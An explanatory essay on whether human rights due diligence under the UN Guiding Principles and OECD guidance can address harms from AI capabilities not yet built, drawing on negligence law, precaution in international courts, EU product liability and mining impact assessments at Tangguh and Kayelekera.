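# Can business human rights due diligence cover harms from AI capabilities that do not yet exist?

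## What human rights due diligence is, and the argument that it cannot reach future capabilities

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for its harm to human rights. The people affected may be its workers, its customers, the neighbours of a plant, or the employees of a supplier several contracts away. The standard account is in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Human rights bodies now expect AI companies to follow the process too. The Council of Europe, in its handbook on human rights and AI, advises businesses to assess and mitigate risks to rights over the whole life of an AI system, from design to deployment.

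That advice is hard to follow for large AI models. A company that trains one often cannot tell what the model will be able to do until training is over, and it may learn of some abilities only from users. By contrast, the owner of a planned factory can find out which chemicals the factory will discharge before construction starts. It is therefore unclear whether a procedure designed for familiar kinds of harm can also deal with harm from abilities that nobody has built yet, or that nobody expected.

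### Where the Guiding Principles come from

Business and human rights became a lasting item on the international agenda in the 1990s, when companies expanded quickly across borders. *UNGPs at 15* (2026), by the think tank IHRB, describes a "governance gap" in which abuses by multinationals went unchecked. A UN expert body tried to close the gap with draft Norms that would have given companies, directly under international law, the same range of human rights duties that states accept by treaty. *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011) recounts that the draft divided business from human rights groups and won little support from governments, and that the UN Commission on Human Rights declined to act on it. In 2005 the Commission created the post of Special Representative to start afresh, and the political scientist John Ruggie took the post.

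Ruggie's answer, which the Human Rights Council welcomed in 2008, was a framework of three pillars. States have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need better access to remedy. The 2011 Guiding Principles turn this framework into 31 principles, each with a commentary. By January 2011, Ruggie's team had held 47 international consultations, and ten companies had tested the due diligence provisions internally.

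The Principles are not a treaty, and Ruggie stated that they create no new obligations in international law. Backer (2025), in *Human Rights Due Diligence in the U.N. Guiding Principles*, finds that they neither require states to make due diligence compulsory nor prohibit them from doing so. The European Union passed a law requiring it in 2024 and cut the law back in February 2026. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, a law firm's briefing, the directive now covers, broadly, EU companies with 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover inside the Union. They have until July 2029 to comply, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. For companies outside such laws, due diligence is an expectation, though investors, customers and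 courts may take an interest in whether a company has met it.

### The procedure, with an example

Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should address harms they are involved in. This responsibility applies to every company, whatever its size or sector, even where national law requires less, and it covers all internationally recognised human rights. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an interpretive guide prepared with Ruggie's collaboration, states that human rights have no equivalent of a carbon offset, so a company cannot make up for failing to respect rights in one place by doing good in another. This will matter for technologies whose makers expect them to do a great deal of good.

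Due diligence has four parts: assessing, acting, tracking and communicating. Suppose a company plans to build a dye works upstream of a village.

To assess the risks, the company's staff find out who drinks from the river, which rights are at stake (such as safe water and health) and how the discharge could harm those people. They should ask the villagers directly, in a language the villagers speak, or consult independent experts or local civil society groups if that is impossible. To act, the company gives someone the authority and budget to deal with what the assessment found, by installing a treatment plant, changing the chemicals or moving the site. To track the results, it tests the water once the works is running and listens to complaints. To communicate, it tells the villagers, and the public where the risks are severe, what it found and what it did about it.

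The company then repeats the work, because it may switch to a new dye, or a drought may leave less water in the river to dilute the old one. The Principles call for new assessments before a new activity or product launch, in anticipation of changes in the surroundings, and periodically after that. A human rights impact assessment, a study of how one project, product or operation affects or could affect people's rights, is therefore only one tool within due diligence. The United Nations guide warns against relying on a single assessment unless the operation and its setting stay largely the same.

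Many companies know the procedure in a six-step version. The OECD (2018), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set it out in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct*, which also covers the environment, bribery and consumer protection:

1. Embed responsible conduct in the company's policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess adverse impacts.
3. Cease, prevent or mitigate them.
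4. Track the results.
5. Communicate how the company is addressing the impacts.
6. Provide remedy, or cooperate in it, where appropriate.

The OECD and UN versions differ mostly in how they group the steps. Steps 2 to 5 of the OECD version are the four operations of the UN version. The Guiding Principles also ask for a policy commitment and for remedy, but list them separately from due diligence. The OECD tells companies to consider the risks before they develop a new product or service, so the procedure is already forward-looking to some extent. In 2026 the OECD added guidance for AI.

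### The terms

An *adverse impact* is harm that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a human right. It is "actual" if it has happened and "potential" if it may happen. A company's "human rights risks" are its potential adverse impacts, so the phrase refers to danger to people, not to the company's finances or reputation.

*Severity* is how bad an impact is, judged by its gravity (scale), the number of people it reaches (scope) and how hard it is to undo (irremediability). At the dye works, a cancer is graver in scale than a skin rash, and harm to a whole town is wider in scope than harm to one household. A poisoned aquifer is harder to remedy than a bad smell, because the smell ends when the discharge stops but the aquifer may stay poisoned for generations. An impact can count as severe on any one of these grounds. A company that cannot deal with everything at once should begin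 with the most severe impacts and those that delay would make irreversible.

Probability matters less in human rights due diligence than in ordinary risk management. Under the United Nations guide, low probability does not offset high severity, and a company may not simply weigh the cost of preventing a harm against the cost of being held accountable for it. The OECD ranks impacts by both severity and likelihood, but it also treats severity as the predominant factor for human rights.

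A company can be involved in a harm in three ways. It can *cause* the harm, as the dye works does if it is the sole or main source of pollution in the village's water. It can *contribute* to the harm, as a clothing retailer does when it changes an order at the last minute without moving the deadline or the price, pushing its supplier to break labour standards. Or the harm can be *directly linked* to its operations, products or services through a business relationship, without the company having contributed to it. One of the guide's examples is a supplier that breaks its contract by passing a retailer's embroidery to children working at home. Another is the use of medical scans by some institutions to screen for female foetuses so that parents can abort them in favour of boys.

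A company that causes a harm should stop or prevent it. One that contributes to a harm should end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. One that is only linked to a harm should use its leverage on the party responsible.

*Leverage* is a company's power to change the conduct of another party that is doing harm. A company with too little leverage should try to increase it, for instance by offering incentives or acting jointly with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how doing so would affect the people concerned.

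*Remedy* means making good a harm that has occurred, through apology, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, punishment or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. Companies are responsible for remedy when they caused or contributed to the harm, but not when they are only linked to it. According to the United Nations commentary, even a company with the best policies may cause a harm that it "has not foreseen or been able to prevent", and it should still take part in the remedy.

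### Three meanings of "not yet built"

The phrase "AI capabilities that do not yet exist" covers at least three situations, and they leave a company knowing very different amounts.

**A planned use** is a new application of a model that already exists. Suppose a hospital group plans to use a commercially available language model to sort patients' messages by urgency. Nobody has built the sorting service, but staff can test the model on last year's messages and check, for example, whether it underrates the urgency of complaints from patients who write in a second language. They also know who the patients are. A 2025 report by the United Nations Working Group on business and human rights addresses the related question of how the Guiding Principles apply when states, and businesses that do not develop AI themselves, buy and deploy it.

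**An anticipated capability** is an ability that someone has described but that no model yet has. One example, which researchers have discussed for years, is the ability to do all the work of an AI research laboratory without people, from choosing the questions to training the model's own successor. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, include some anticipated capabilities in their safety policies as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. A company can name such an ability and perhaps test for early signs of it, but it is much less clear whose rights a self-running laboratory would affect, or how.

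**An unanticipated capability** is an ability that nobody had described before it was found in a trained or released model. Describing such an ability in advance would make it anticipated, so it helps to imagine an example in hindsight. Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that finds fractures in X-rays. Two years later, a researcher discovers that the model can also tell patients' ethnic origin from the images. No radiologist at those hospitals can do this, and in this example nobody had ever thought to look for it. By then hundreds of clinics use the model, and an insurer with access to the scans could use it to discriminate.

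The X-ray ability might also help doctors study why a disease is more common in one population than in another. It would then be a *dual-use capability*, meaning one that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Planned uses and anticipated capabilities can also be dual-use.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can accept that due diligence is effective for the dye works and still deny that it can apply to AI capabilities that do not yet exist.

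1. Due diligence needs a harm that someone can foresee.
2. It needs a responsible party with influence over whoever does the harm.
3. It needs odds and severity that a company can rank, and people whom it can consult and compensate.
4. Capabilities not yet built supply none of these.

Therefore due diligence cannot cover them.

The Principles themselves give good support to the demand for a foreseeable harm. According to the United Nations commentary, the purpose of assessment is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of ...". This usually means studying the human rights situation before the activity begins, identifying who may be affected, listing the rights that apply, and projecting how the activity could harm those people. The dye company can do all of this with a map and a few weeks of interviews. A developer considering an ability that no model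 has shown has no specific context or people to study, and quite possibly no activity. The UN Global Compact, the UN's initiative for companies, advises treating fast-spreading technologies as "emerging" for due diligence while regulation is nascent and their effects on human rights are uncertain. The label is sensible, but it doesn't help developers work out what to look for. Some of those who want to apply due diligence to AI have seen the same gap. The sustainability consultancy BSR (2018), in *Implementing human rights due diligence*, the third of three working papers on AI, proposed new methods to deal with "the uncertain impacts of the future".

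Another worry is that a developer may have little influence over harms so far removed from it. A dye works controls its own drain, and a retailer can put pressure on the dye works by threatening to take its orders elsewhere. If harm comes from an ability that surfaces after a model's release, the person who misuses it may be a stranger to the developer, perhaps someone running a copy that the developer can no longer withdraw. Before the ability exists, the developer cannot say what sort of person that would be.

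The third premise combines several requirements from different parts of the procedure. To rank impacts and decide which to address first, a company needs at least a rough idea of how grave each would be and how many people it would affect. For consultation, it needs people to talk to. The village has a few hundred residents with names and addresses, but the people a future model might harm could live anywhere, and some may not have been born. Remedy comes later, when the victims exist, but someone must still be able to find them and trace their injuries to a company.

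If due diligence needs everything in premises 1 to 3, it cannot reach a capability that lacks even one of these things, so premise 4 is stronger than the sceptic needs. A defender can answer each requirement by showing either that due diligence can do without it or that an unbuilt capability can meet it. Premise 4 also makes no distinction between the hospital's message sorter and the X-ray surprise. The conclusion treats due diligence as something that works or fails as a whole, but a company that cannot assess a harm in advance might still be able to track and remedy it.

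The following sections check each premise against the law, practice in older industries and the methods of frontier developers. They begin with foreseeability, which courts have long had tests for.

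## When a harm counts as foreseeable

Courts have had to decide since Roman times what a person ought to have foreseen. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale (2017), in *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles*, trace the idea of diligence to the *diligens paterfamilias*, the prudent head of a household. A Roman who harmed someone by accident was liable if he had been less careful than such a person, even if he had not foreseen the danger, because the court asked what a careful man would have foreseen. English law later turned this figure into the "reasonable man" of negligence cases. The United Nations' interpretive guide, as quoted in the teaching resource *Human Rights Due Diligence*, cites a definition of due diligence based on what "a reasonable and prudent [person]" would do in the circumstances.

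An objective test of this kind also protects people from being judged in hindsight. In 1947 two patients at an English hospital lost the use of their legs after spinal anaesthetics. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. A textbook first warned doctors of this danger in 1951. In the patients' case, *Roe v Minister of Health*, the Court of Appeal found in 1954 that nobody had been negligent. Lord Denning said that the court must not look at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles".

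A defendant does not have to have foreseen the details of how a harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. While two boys were playing there, a lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords allowed his claim because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

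This bears on the sceptic's first premise, that due diligence needs a harm someone can foresee. A company may fail to foresee an AI system's ability even when the resulting harm is of a familiar kind. In the X-ray example, nobody expected software for finding fractures to detect ethnic origin, but privacy lawyers have worried for decades that medical records may reveal more about a patient than the doctor asked for. A court might well call the harm foreseeable if it described it as a loss of medical privacy, but might not if it described it as ethnic discrimination by means of fracture software.

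However, a broad description can be too vague to act on. "Someone may misuse this model" is true of every model, so it doesn't help a developer decide what to change. To be useful in due diligence, a description must be general enough to cover unexpected harms and specific enough to suggest a precaution, such as restricting who may keep copies of the scans.

### How far ahead the Guiding Principles look

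The sceptic relied on the commentary's stated aim of understanding specific impacts on specific people, but other wording in Principles 17 and 18 is more open. The United Nations expects companies to assess potential impacts as well as actual ones, and to begin "as early as possible" in the development of a new activity or relationship. The stated reason is that a company can already raise or lower the risks when it drafts its contracts. Neither principle sets a time horizon, and the word "foreseeable" does not appear in the two principles or their commentaries. The study of local conditions before an activity starts, which looked like a fatal obstacle for AI, is only "typically" part of an assessment, and only "where possible".

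The timing of assessments also depends on the company's own actions, which it knows about, rather than on what its product will turn out to be able to do. A major decision calls for a new assessment, as does a product launch, and deciding to train a larger model is plainly a major decision. At that point, staff can ask which people supplied the data, who will have access to the finished model, what harm its predecessors did, and whether the company could withdraw the model if something went wrong. They don't need a list of the model's future abilities to answer these questions, and before launch they can test the finished model.

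Tests miss some abilities. In the X-ray example, two years pass between the sale and the discovery, and only the periodic assessments could have shortened that gap. The company would have had to follow research on similar models and ask its hospitals what they were doing with the scans. The commentary calls for assessments at "regular intervals" but doesn't say how long the intervals should be, and a year is a long time for software that hundreds of clinics use every day. A late discovery is also much less useful if the company can no longer change or recall what it sold.

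### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

People mean different things when they call a harm "unforeseeable." The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921, and later writers on environmental policy added ignorance as a third category.

- **Risk:** the company knows what harm may occur and how likely it is.
- **Uncertainty:** the company knows what harm may occur but cannot put odds on it.
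- **Ignorance:** the company does not know what the harm is, so there is nothing to put odds on.

The standard example of ignorance is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers adopted them as refrigerants around 1930 because they did not burn or poison people, which made them much safer than the ammonia and sulphur dioxide they replaced. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. A conscientious assessor in 1930 would have considered fire, poisoning and leaks, and approved the product.

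A planned use mostly involves risk. The hospital group can run its message sorter on last year's messages and count the mistakes. If the sorter puts 3 in every 100 urgent messages into the slow queue, and 2,000 urgent messages arrive each month, about 60 patients a month will wait when they shouldn't. Some uncertainty remains because nobody knows yet whether nurses will stop checking the slow queue once they trust the software.

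Anticipated capabilities mostly fall under uncertainty. For example, a future model might be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The harm is clear enough (people would fall ill and die), but there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. The case of the self-running research laboratory is closer to ignorance, because the harm itself is unclear.

A company starts out ignorant of a capability it did not anticipate, but that ignorance does not last. Once the researcher publishes the finding about X-rays, the company is uncertain only about how often insurers will exploit it, and after a few years of complaints it may be able to estimate the rate. It is an empirical question how much of the initial ignorance developers could remove by forecasting a model's abilities.

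Under the Roman test and most tests derived from it, a harm is legally unforeseeable only if no one whom a careful company could reasonably have consulted knew of the risk. A company therefore has no excuse for not knowing about a risk that a university group described in a paper last spring.

Premise 1 is therefore too strong. A company can take precautions against a harm without knowing its odds, as people do when they fit a smoke alarm without calculating the chance of a fire. It cannot design a precaution against a harm that nobody has imagined, although general measures, such as keeping the ability to switch a product off, may still help.

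### The dispute over fault

A company cannot prevent a harm that nobody has foreseen, but it can compensate the people affected after it happens. Legal scholars and John Ruggie, who wrote the Guiding Principles, disagree about whether it should.

Bonnitcha and McCorquodale point out that "due diligence" has two meanings. Business people use it for a process, such as the checks a buyer makes before acquiring a firm, while human rights lawyers use it for a standard of conduct, which anyone who takes enough care has met even if harm follows. If the lawyers' meaning applied to the whole corporate responsibility to respect human rights, a company that took every reasonable step and still caused a disaster would owe its victims nothing.

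They reject that result for harm a company causes itself. They argue that a business has a "strict – or no fault – responsibility" for its own impacts, based partly on the wording of the Principles. Under Principle 13, companies should "avoid" causing or contributing to harm through their own activities, but need only "seek to prevent" harm linked to them through business partners. Principle 22, on remedy, makes no exception for companies that were careful.

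They also make a practical argument, using the example of Bhopal, the Indian city where gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. The victims should not have to prove that the company maintained its safety systems badly, because the company holds the maintenance records. If a company owed remedy only for carelessness, it could always blame bad luck, and few outsiders could show otherwise. The argument is at least as strong for AI developers, because outsiders rarely see their training data and internal test results.

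Bonnitcha and McCorquodale think a company meets the Principles' requirements on harm done by third parties if it took reasonable steps to influence its business partners. They take this distinction between a company's own harms and those of third parties from international human rights law, under which a state is responsible for its own violations regardless of fault, but for private violence only if it failed to take proper steps against it.

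Ruggie and Sherman (2017), in a reply also titled *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles*, object to the borrowing. Sherman had been a senior legal adviser to Ruggie's UN mandate. They argue that the corporate responsibility comes from a social norm, so the law of state responsibility is not relevant. In their view, the responsibility depends on how the company is involved in the harm. Due diligence is how a company discovers its involvement, and remedy is proportionate to it. Ruggie had earlier compared the rule to the sign in a pottery shop, under which customers own what they break or help to break.

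Ruggie and Sherman claim that, under the rival rule, a company that did its due diligence but failed to foresee the harm would have no duty of remedy. Their own summary of the rival view shows that this is inaccurate for harm the company itself caused. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale (2017), in *A rejoinder to John Gerard Ruggie & John F. Sherman, III*, object that the reply mischaracterised their central argument. They also list a company's responsibility for "contributing" to harm among the main points in dispute.

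The two sides therefore disagree less than their tone suggests. Suppose the X-ray company's own appointment software had picked up the pattern in the images and sorted patients by ethnic origin without the company knowing. The company would have caused the harm, and both sides would say it should provide a remedy, even if nobody could have foreseen the problem.

In the earlier example, an insurer uses the scans to discriminate. If this counts as the insurer's harm, Bonnitcha and McCorquodale would ask only whether the X-ray company took reasonable steps, and it could not have taken any against a danger nobody knew of. Ruggie and Sherman would ask whether the company contributed to the harm. If it did, it owes a share of the remedy, whether or not anyone foresaw the harm. If it is only linked to the harm, it owes no remedy but should put whatever pressure it can on the insurer.

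The text favours Ruggie and Sherman on contribution, because the commentary's passage on remedy for unforeseen harm expressly includes companies that "contribute to" it. This matters a great deal in practice for AI, since much of the harm that people fear from capable models would happen through a user's actions.

Responsibility under the Guiding Principles does not determine legal liability. A business in the position of the 1947 hospital would owe its patients a remedy under the Principles but could still win in court. The United Nations commentary also separates the two, stating that due diligence should help a company answer legal claims but that the company should not assume due diligence will "automatically and fully absolve" it from liability.

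### One surveillance product, two customers

If a company must remedy unforeseen harms it contributes to, the scope of that duty depends on what counts as contributing. The OECD addresses this question in its 2026 *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which says companies should consider the "known or reasonably foreseeable circumstances" of a system's intended use, and also "reasonably foreseeable improper use or misuse". A developer should therefore consider foreseeable uses that its terms of service prohibit. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also makes foreseeability part of its definition of a catastrophic risk.

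The OECD illustrates the idea with a fictional Company X, which makes an AI system that monitors workers through cameras, emails, laptop programs and internal messages. The system flags behaviour such as fatigue or frequent negative remarks about the employer. Company X sells it to Company A, which has reportedly been fined for union busting and for monitoring workers without their consent. Company A installs it in a warehouse and uses the results to dismiss people it suspects of organising a union. The OECD concludes that Company X contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to hurt people, the design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made abuse more likely.

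An academic institution then gets the same system for a productivity study, but also uses it to watch its own employees without their informed consent. In the OECD's view, Company X did not substantially facilitate the harm this time, because the stated purpose was unlikely to hurt anyone and the customer was "not foreseeably high risk".

The technology is the same in both cases, so whether the harm was foreseeable depends on what the seller could learn about the buyer. A seller can learn a good deal about a buyer even when the product is new. A developer could therefore check buyers before it releases a model whose abilities it only partly understands.

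But the second verdict is too lenient on Company X. A university is an employer, and software that flags complaints about an employer is obviously useful to any employer that owns it. Under the OECD's own test, Company X should have considered foreseeable misuse as well as the purpose the customer wrote on the form. If it had, it would probably have asked whose emails the study would cover.

The example also complicates Ruggie and Sherman's position that remedy does not depend on whether the company foresaw the harm, because the OECD uses foreseeability to decide whether the company contributed to the harm. A seller therefore tends not to count as contributing to a harm that no seller could have expected. It is at most directly linked to the harm and owes no remedy. By this reasoning, the X-ray company would owe nothing for the insurer's discrimination, at least until it learned of it. The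 OECD adds that involvement can change over time. In another of its fictional examples, a company that is only linked to a harm may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying from the harmful supplier and does nothing. A developer that kept selling the X-ray model unchanged after learning of the discrimination would be in a similar position.

The OECD ranks risks mostly by looking at past harms. Its table of priorities has a single column for "Likelihood / Probability / Foreseeability", as if the three words meant the same thing. Both examples in that column involve harms already reported: bad actors have misused similar systems, according to numerous reports, and 20% of a chatbot's users report it for sharing violent content. A company that took the column literally would give a low score to any harm without a history, including every harm from a capability that does not yet exist.

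Other parts of the guidance are less restrictive. The OECD expects companies that develop new technology to anticipate its adverse impacts, and the guidance's examples of high-risk uses include making biological weapons easier to produce. The OECD also chose a "risk-agnostic" approach, with no fixed list of risks, so that the guidance will not go out of date. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the guidance for giving too few examples of the harms AI can do. The lack of examples matters most for harms that have not happened yet, because companies have no incident reports to consult instead.

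### Precaution in international law

International courts have faced a similar question in environmental cases about how much evidence of danger is needed to create a duty to act. A mining company may work the deep seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a Pacific island with about ten thousand people, wanted to sponsor such a company but feared it could not pay for an accident. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on sponsors' duties in February 2011, at the request of the International Seabed Authority. Nobody had yet mined the deep seabed commercially, and biologists had barely begun to survey what lives there.

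The Chamber held that precaution is an integral part of due diligence. A sponsoring state must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even where the scientific evidence about the possible damage is insufficient. The Chamber also held that the standard may rise as knowledge improves, so measures that meet it today may later fall short.

The Chamber's test requires only a plausible indication of danger, which is much less than a probability. It therefore covers uncertain harms, including those from most anticipated capabilities. If several research groups explain how a future model could help to make a virus, the developer has a plausible indication. But the test still requires some sign of danger, so it would not have covered CFCs in 1930 and doesn't cover an AI ability that nobody has thought of.

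Under the opinion, a sponsoring state that has met its duties is not liable for damage caused by the mining company. If the company cannot pay, the damage goes uncompensated. The Chamber suggested that the Seabed Authority consider a trust fund to fill this gap.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. It held that this standard is stringent and that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. It also held that states must regulate the emissions of private companies under their jurisdiction. The opinion has more authority than the Chamber's, but it is weaker support for acting on thin evidence, because the sources and effects of greenhouse gases are well studied and the Court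 could rely on decades of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

Both opinions concern states, and a company cannot breach either of them. Ruggie and Sherman's objection to borrowing from state law would also apply here. A state can ban, license and tax, and it answers to other states for what crosses its borders. A company has none of these powers, and its competitors may release a product that it holds back. The due diligence in these opinions also largely means controlling other people's conduct, whereas a developer that trains a model carries out the dangerous activity itself.

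That last difference arguably strengthens the case for precaution. If a sponsor must heed plausible warnings about a contractor's mining, it is hard to see why the contractor may ignore them. Some international standards already ask companies to take precautions. The UN Global Compact asks its members to support a precautionary approach to environmental challenges, and the OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies contain a rule close to the Court's. These texts concern the environment, but the reason behind them, that waiting for proof may mean waiting until the damage is permanent, also applies to harm to people. A government can also turn its own duty into law for companies, as sponsoring states must do for seabed miners.

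The usual objection to precaution, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed, is that it gives no guidance when every option carries risks. Delaying a model that reads X-rays, for example, may lead to the deaths of patients whose fractures or tumours go unseen. This is a good argument against a rule that stops everything until someone proves it safe, but the two opinions don't contain such a rule. A developer can respond to a plausible indication by testing for the ability, releasing the model to a few hospitals first or keeping it on its own servers, each of which gives up much less than abandoning the model.

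### The defence for undiscoverable defects

European product law addresses harm that nobody could have foreseen. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

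The manufacturer then has several defences. One, the development risk defence, applies if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. As with the Roman householder, what the company itself knew is irrelevant. Under the 1985 directive, the Court of Justice held in 1997 that the most advanced knowledge counts, as long as it was accessible. Its Advocate General gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to have read. With machine translation and online archives, fewer findings are that remote today.

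In 1985 the defence depended on the state of knowledge when the producer put the product into circulation. The new defence refers to that moment "or" the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control, which includes the time when the manufacturer can still supply software updates. The "or" leaves some room for argument. But on the reading that the new directive's preamble supports, a developer that keeps updating its model cannot rely indefinitely on what scientists knew at launch, and a flaw is discoverable once a researcher has published it.

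An English case on the old directive shows how narrow the defence can be. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when no test could identify the infected bags. The High Court rejected the defence because doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, and the judge held that the defence does not cover a known danger. If courts read the new directive in the same way, a developer will find it hard to call a danger undiscoverable after describing it in its own safety policy. This might tempt companies to describe fewer dangers, but that would help them little where other people's published research counts against them.

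Member states can also depart from the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the 1985 directive, and the new directive allows states to keep such rules, or to introduce them for particular kinds of product where the public interest justifies it. Whether a patient injured by an undiscoverable defect receives compensation may therefore depend on the country.

The patients in the X-ray example could not claim under the directive for discrimination or invasion of privacy alone, so the manufacturer would not need the defence. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. The Guiding Principles cover discrimination and invasion of privacy and contain no exception for undiscoverable defects, but they give the patients no right to sue.

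## Mining, oil and gas: assessing a project before it exists

Mining and energy companies routinely assess projects that exist only as drawings. Many governments won't issue a permit, and many banks won't lend, until a company has described whom its project could harm and how it will prevent that harm. Environmental assessments of this kind date from the 1970s, and companies began to commission similar studies of human rights around 2000. If these forecasts are reasonably accurate, due diligence can cover things that haven't been built. The sceptic, whose fourth premise is that it can't, would then need a different objection to covering future AI capabilities.

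### From baseline to monitoring

A pre-construction assessment begins with a *baseline study*, a record of conditions at the site before the company changes them. Field teams test the water, count households, and ask residents about their livelihoods, their health and how the police treat them. Without this record, nobody can tell later what the project changed.

Before mining began at Kayelekera, a uranium mine in northern Malawi, a study measured 1.4 becquerels of uranium per litre in a stream below the future pit. *Kayelekera HRIA Monitoring Summary* (Salcito and Wielga, 2015) reports that CRIIRAD, a French radiation watchdog, measured 65 becquerels per litre there in 2012. Without that baseline, CRIIRAD's result could not have been compared with conditions before the mine. Nobody had measured how common HIV was in the surrounding villages, so when the mine later supported testing and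 treatment, nobody could tell whether this had slowed the disease.

Next, the assessors map the people whom the project could affect, because the same pollution can affect people's rights differently. *Conducting an Effective Human Rights Impact Assessment*, a guide from the consultancy BSR (Natour and Davis Pluess, 2013), points out that a contaminated river infringes the right to water of neighbours who drink from it, but that low levels of contamination may not infringe the rights of people who only use it for recreation. A good map also includes people who have not arrived yet. Large mines attract job-seekers and traders, and assessors can estimate roughly how many will come without knowing who they will be.

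To project the impacts, the assessors combine this map with the engineers' plans for how much land and water the project will need, how many workers it will hire and which chemicals its lorries will carry. Experience elsewhere fills some of the gaps. At the Trident copper project in Zambia, assessors made HIV a priority because local people were vulnerable to it and it had been a problem at other African mines (Knoblauch, Divall and colleagues, 2017, *Experience and lessons from health impact assessment guiding prevention and control*).

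The mitigation plan then sets out what the company will change, who is responsible and who pays. Once building starts, monitors compare the results with the forecasts and correct the plan. This work has to continue for the life of the project because a mine poses different risks during construction, operation and closure. BSR spent three months with a mining company in Southeast Asia that was still at the permit stage, and added human rights risks to the company's existing risk register. The register's ten largest entries go to the company's president.

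### What happened at Tangguh and Kayelekera

BP runs the Tangguh gas project in Bintuni Bay, in the Indonesian part of New Guinea. In April 2002 Bennett Freeman, a former US State Department official, and the lawyer Gare Smith gave BP an assessment of the project's human rights risks, according to the campaign group Down to Earth. BP made its final decision to build in March 2005, so it had almost three years to act on the findings beforehand.

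The obvious danger was violence by the security forces. Soldiers guarding the Grasberg mine, in the same region, and a gas field in Aceh had been accused of torture and killing. Down to Earth's *BP and Tangguh test* describes BP's plan to rely on local goodwill instead of a heavy guard. The plant has operated since 2009, and outside monitors have reported no killings there comparable to those alleged at Grasberg and in Aceh.

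That outcome makes the warning hard to score as a forecast. The warning was correct if BP's plan prevented the violence, but exaggerated if the army would have stayed away anyway. The same difficulty affects any forecast that people act on, including a developer's warning that a future model could help make weapons.

Other disputes did arise. In January 2005, 300 people and organisations wrote to BP's chief executive to say that the project was failing to meet its human rights commitments. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia/W. Papua* (2006) records that an independent panel found tension between communities over revenues and called for better communication, but also found overall consensus in favour of the project. According to the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, the lenders required an external panel to review each year whether the project complied with its environmental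 assessment and its plans for resettlement and indigenous peoples.

Outsiders cannot compare all of Freeman and Smith's predictions with events, because BP published only a seven-page summary of their recommendations and its own reply, ten months after receiving the study. Companies in the industry commonly keep such assessments private. An assessment of a proposed gas project in Papua New Guinea, published in 2019, was the first that the public there could read, according to UQ Sustainable Minerals Institute's *First public human rights report into PNG gas industry* (2019).

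In 2007 a group of NGOs sued the government of Malawi and Paladin, the Australian owner of the Kayelekera mine, demanding that they publish the mine's environmental study and consult local communities before the project began. The parties settled out of court, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Paladin lawsuit (re Malawi)*. NomoGaia, a non-profit group, began the human rights assessment in 2009 at its own expense, too late to influence most of the construction.

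NomoGaia's assessors predicted that better roads and an influx of job-seekers would spread HIV. Paladin, which had no HIV policy at the time, later helped bring antiretroviral drugs to the area. When national supplies ran out in 2011, the local clinic had enough in stock for its patients. By 2015 health workers reported a slow decline in HIV in the district. As at Tangguh, if the prediction was correct and the response worked, the outcome would look much the same as if the prediction had been wrong.

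Other effects came as a surprise. Some workers spent their wages on cattle, whose dung polluted the streams, and Paladin had to make sure that everyone could use a well. The local school grew from 153 pupils in 2006 to 513 in 2010. Families in other villages had begun sending children there alone, and staff found some of them sleeping in the classrooms. In March 2011, the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan brought down the price of uranium. Paladin laid off workers who had borrowed heavily from local banks, and in February 2014 it stopped production. The workforce fell from more than 1,000 to just over 200.

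Metal prices often fall, so an assessor could have asked in 2009 what would happen to indebted workers if the price of uranium fell. Asking this did not require predicting the tsunami that caused the Fukushima disaster, which no assessor could have done.

The mine has since reopened under another company, Lotus Resources. *Kayelekera optimistic on uranium production* (Lumwira, 2026) reports that the mine produced about 151 tonnes of uranium in its first year, less than planned, partly because of problems with its sulphuric acid supply. Any 2009 forecast about jobs or water now needs redoing for the new owner.

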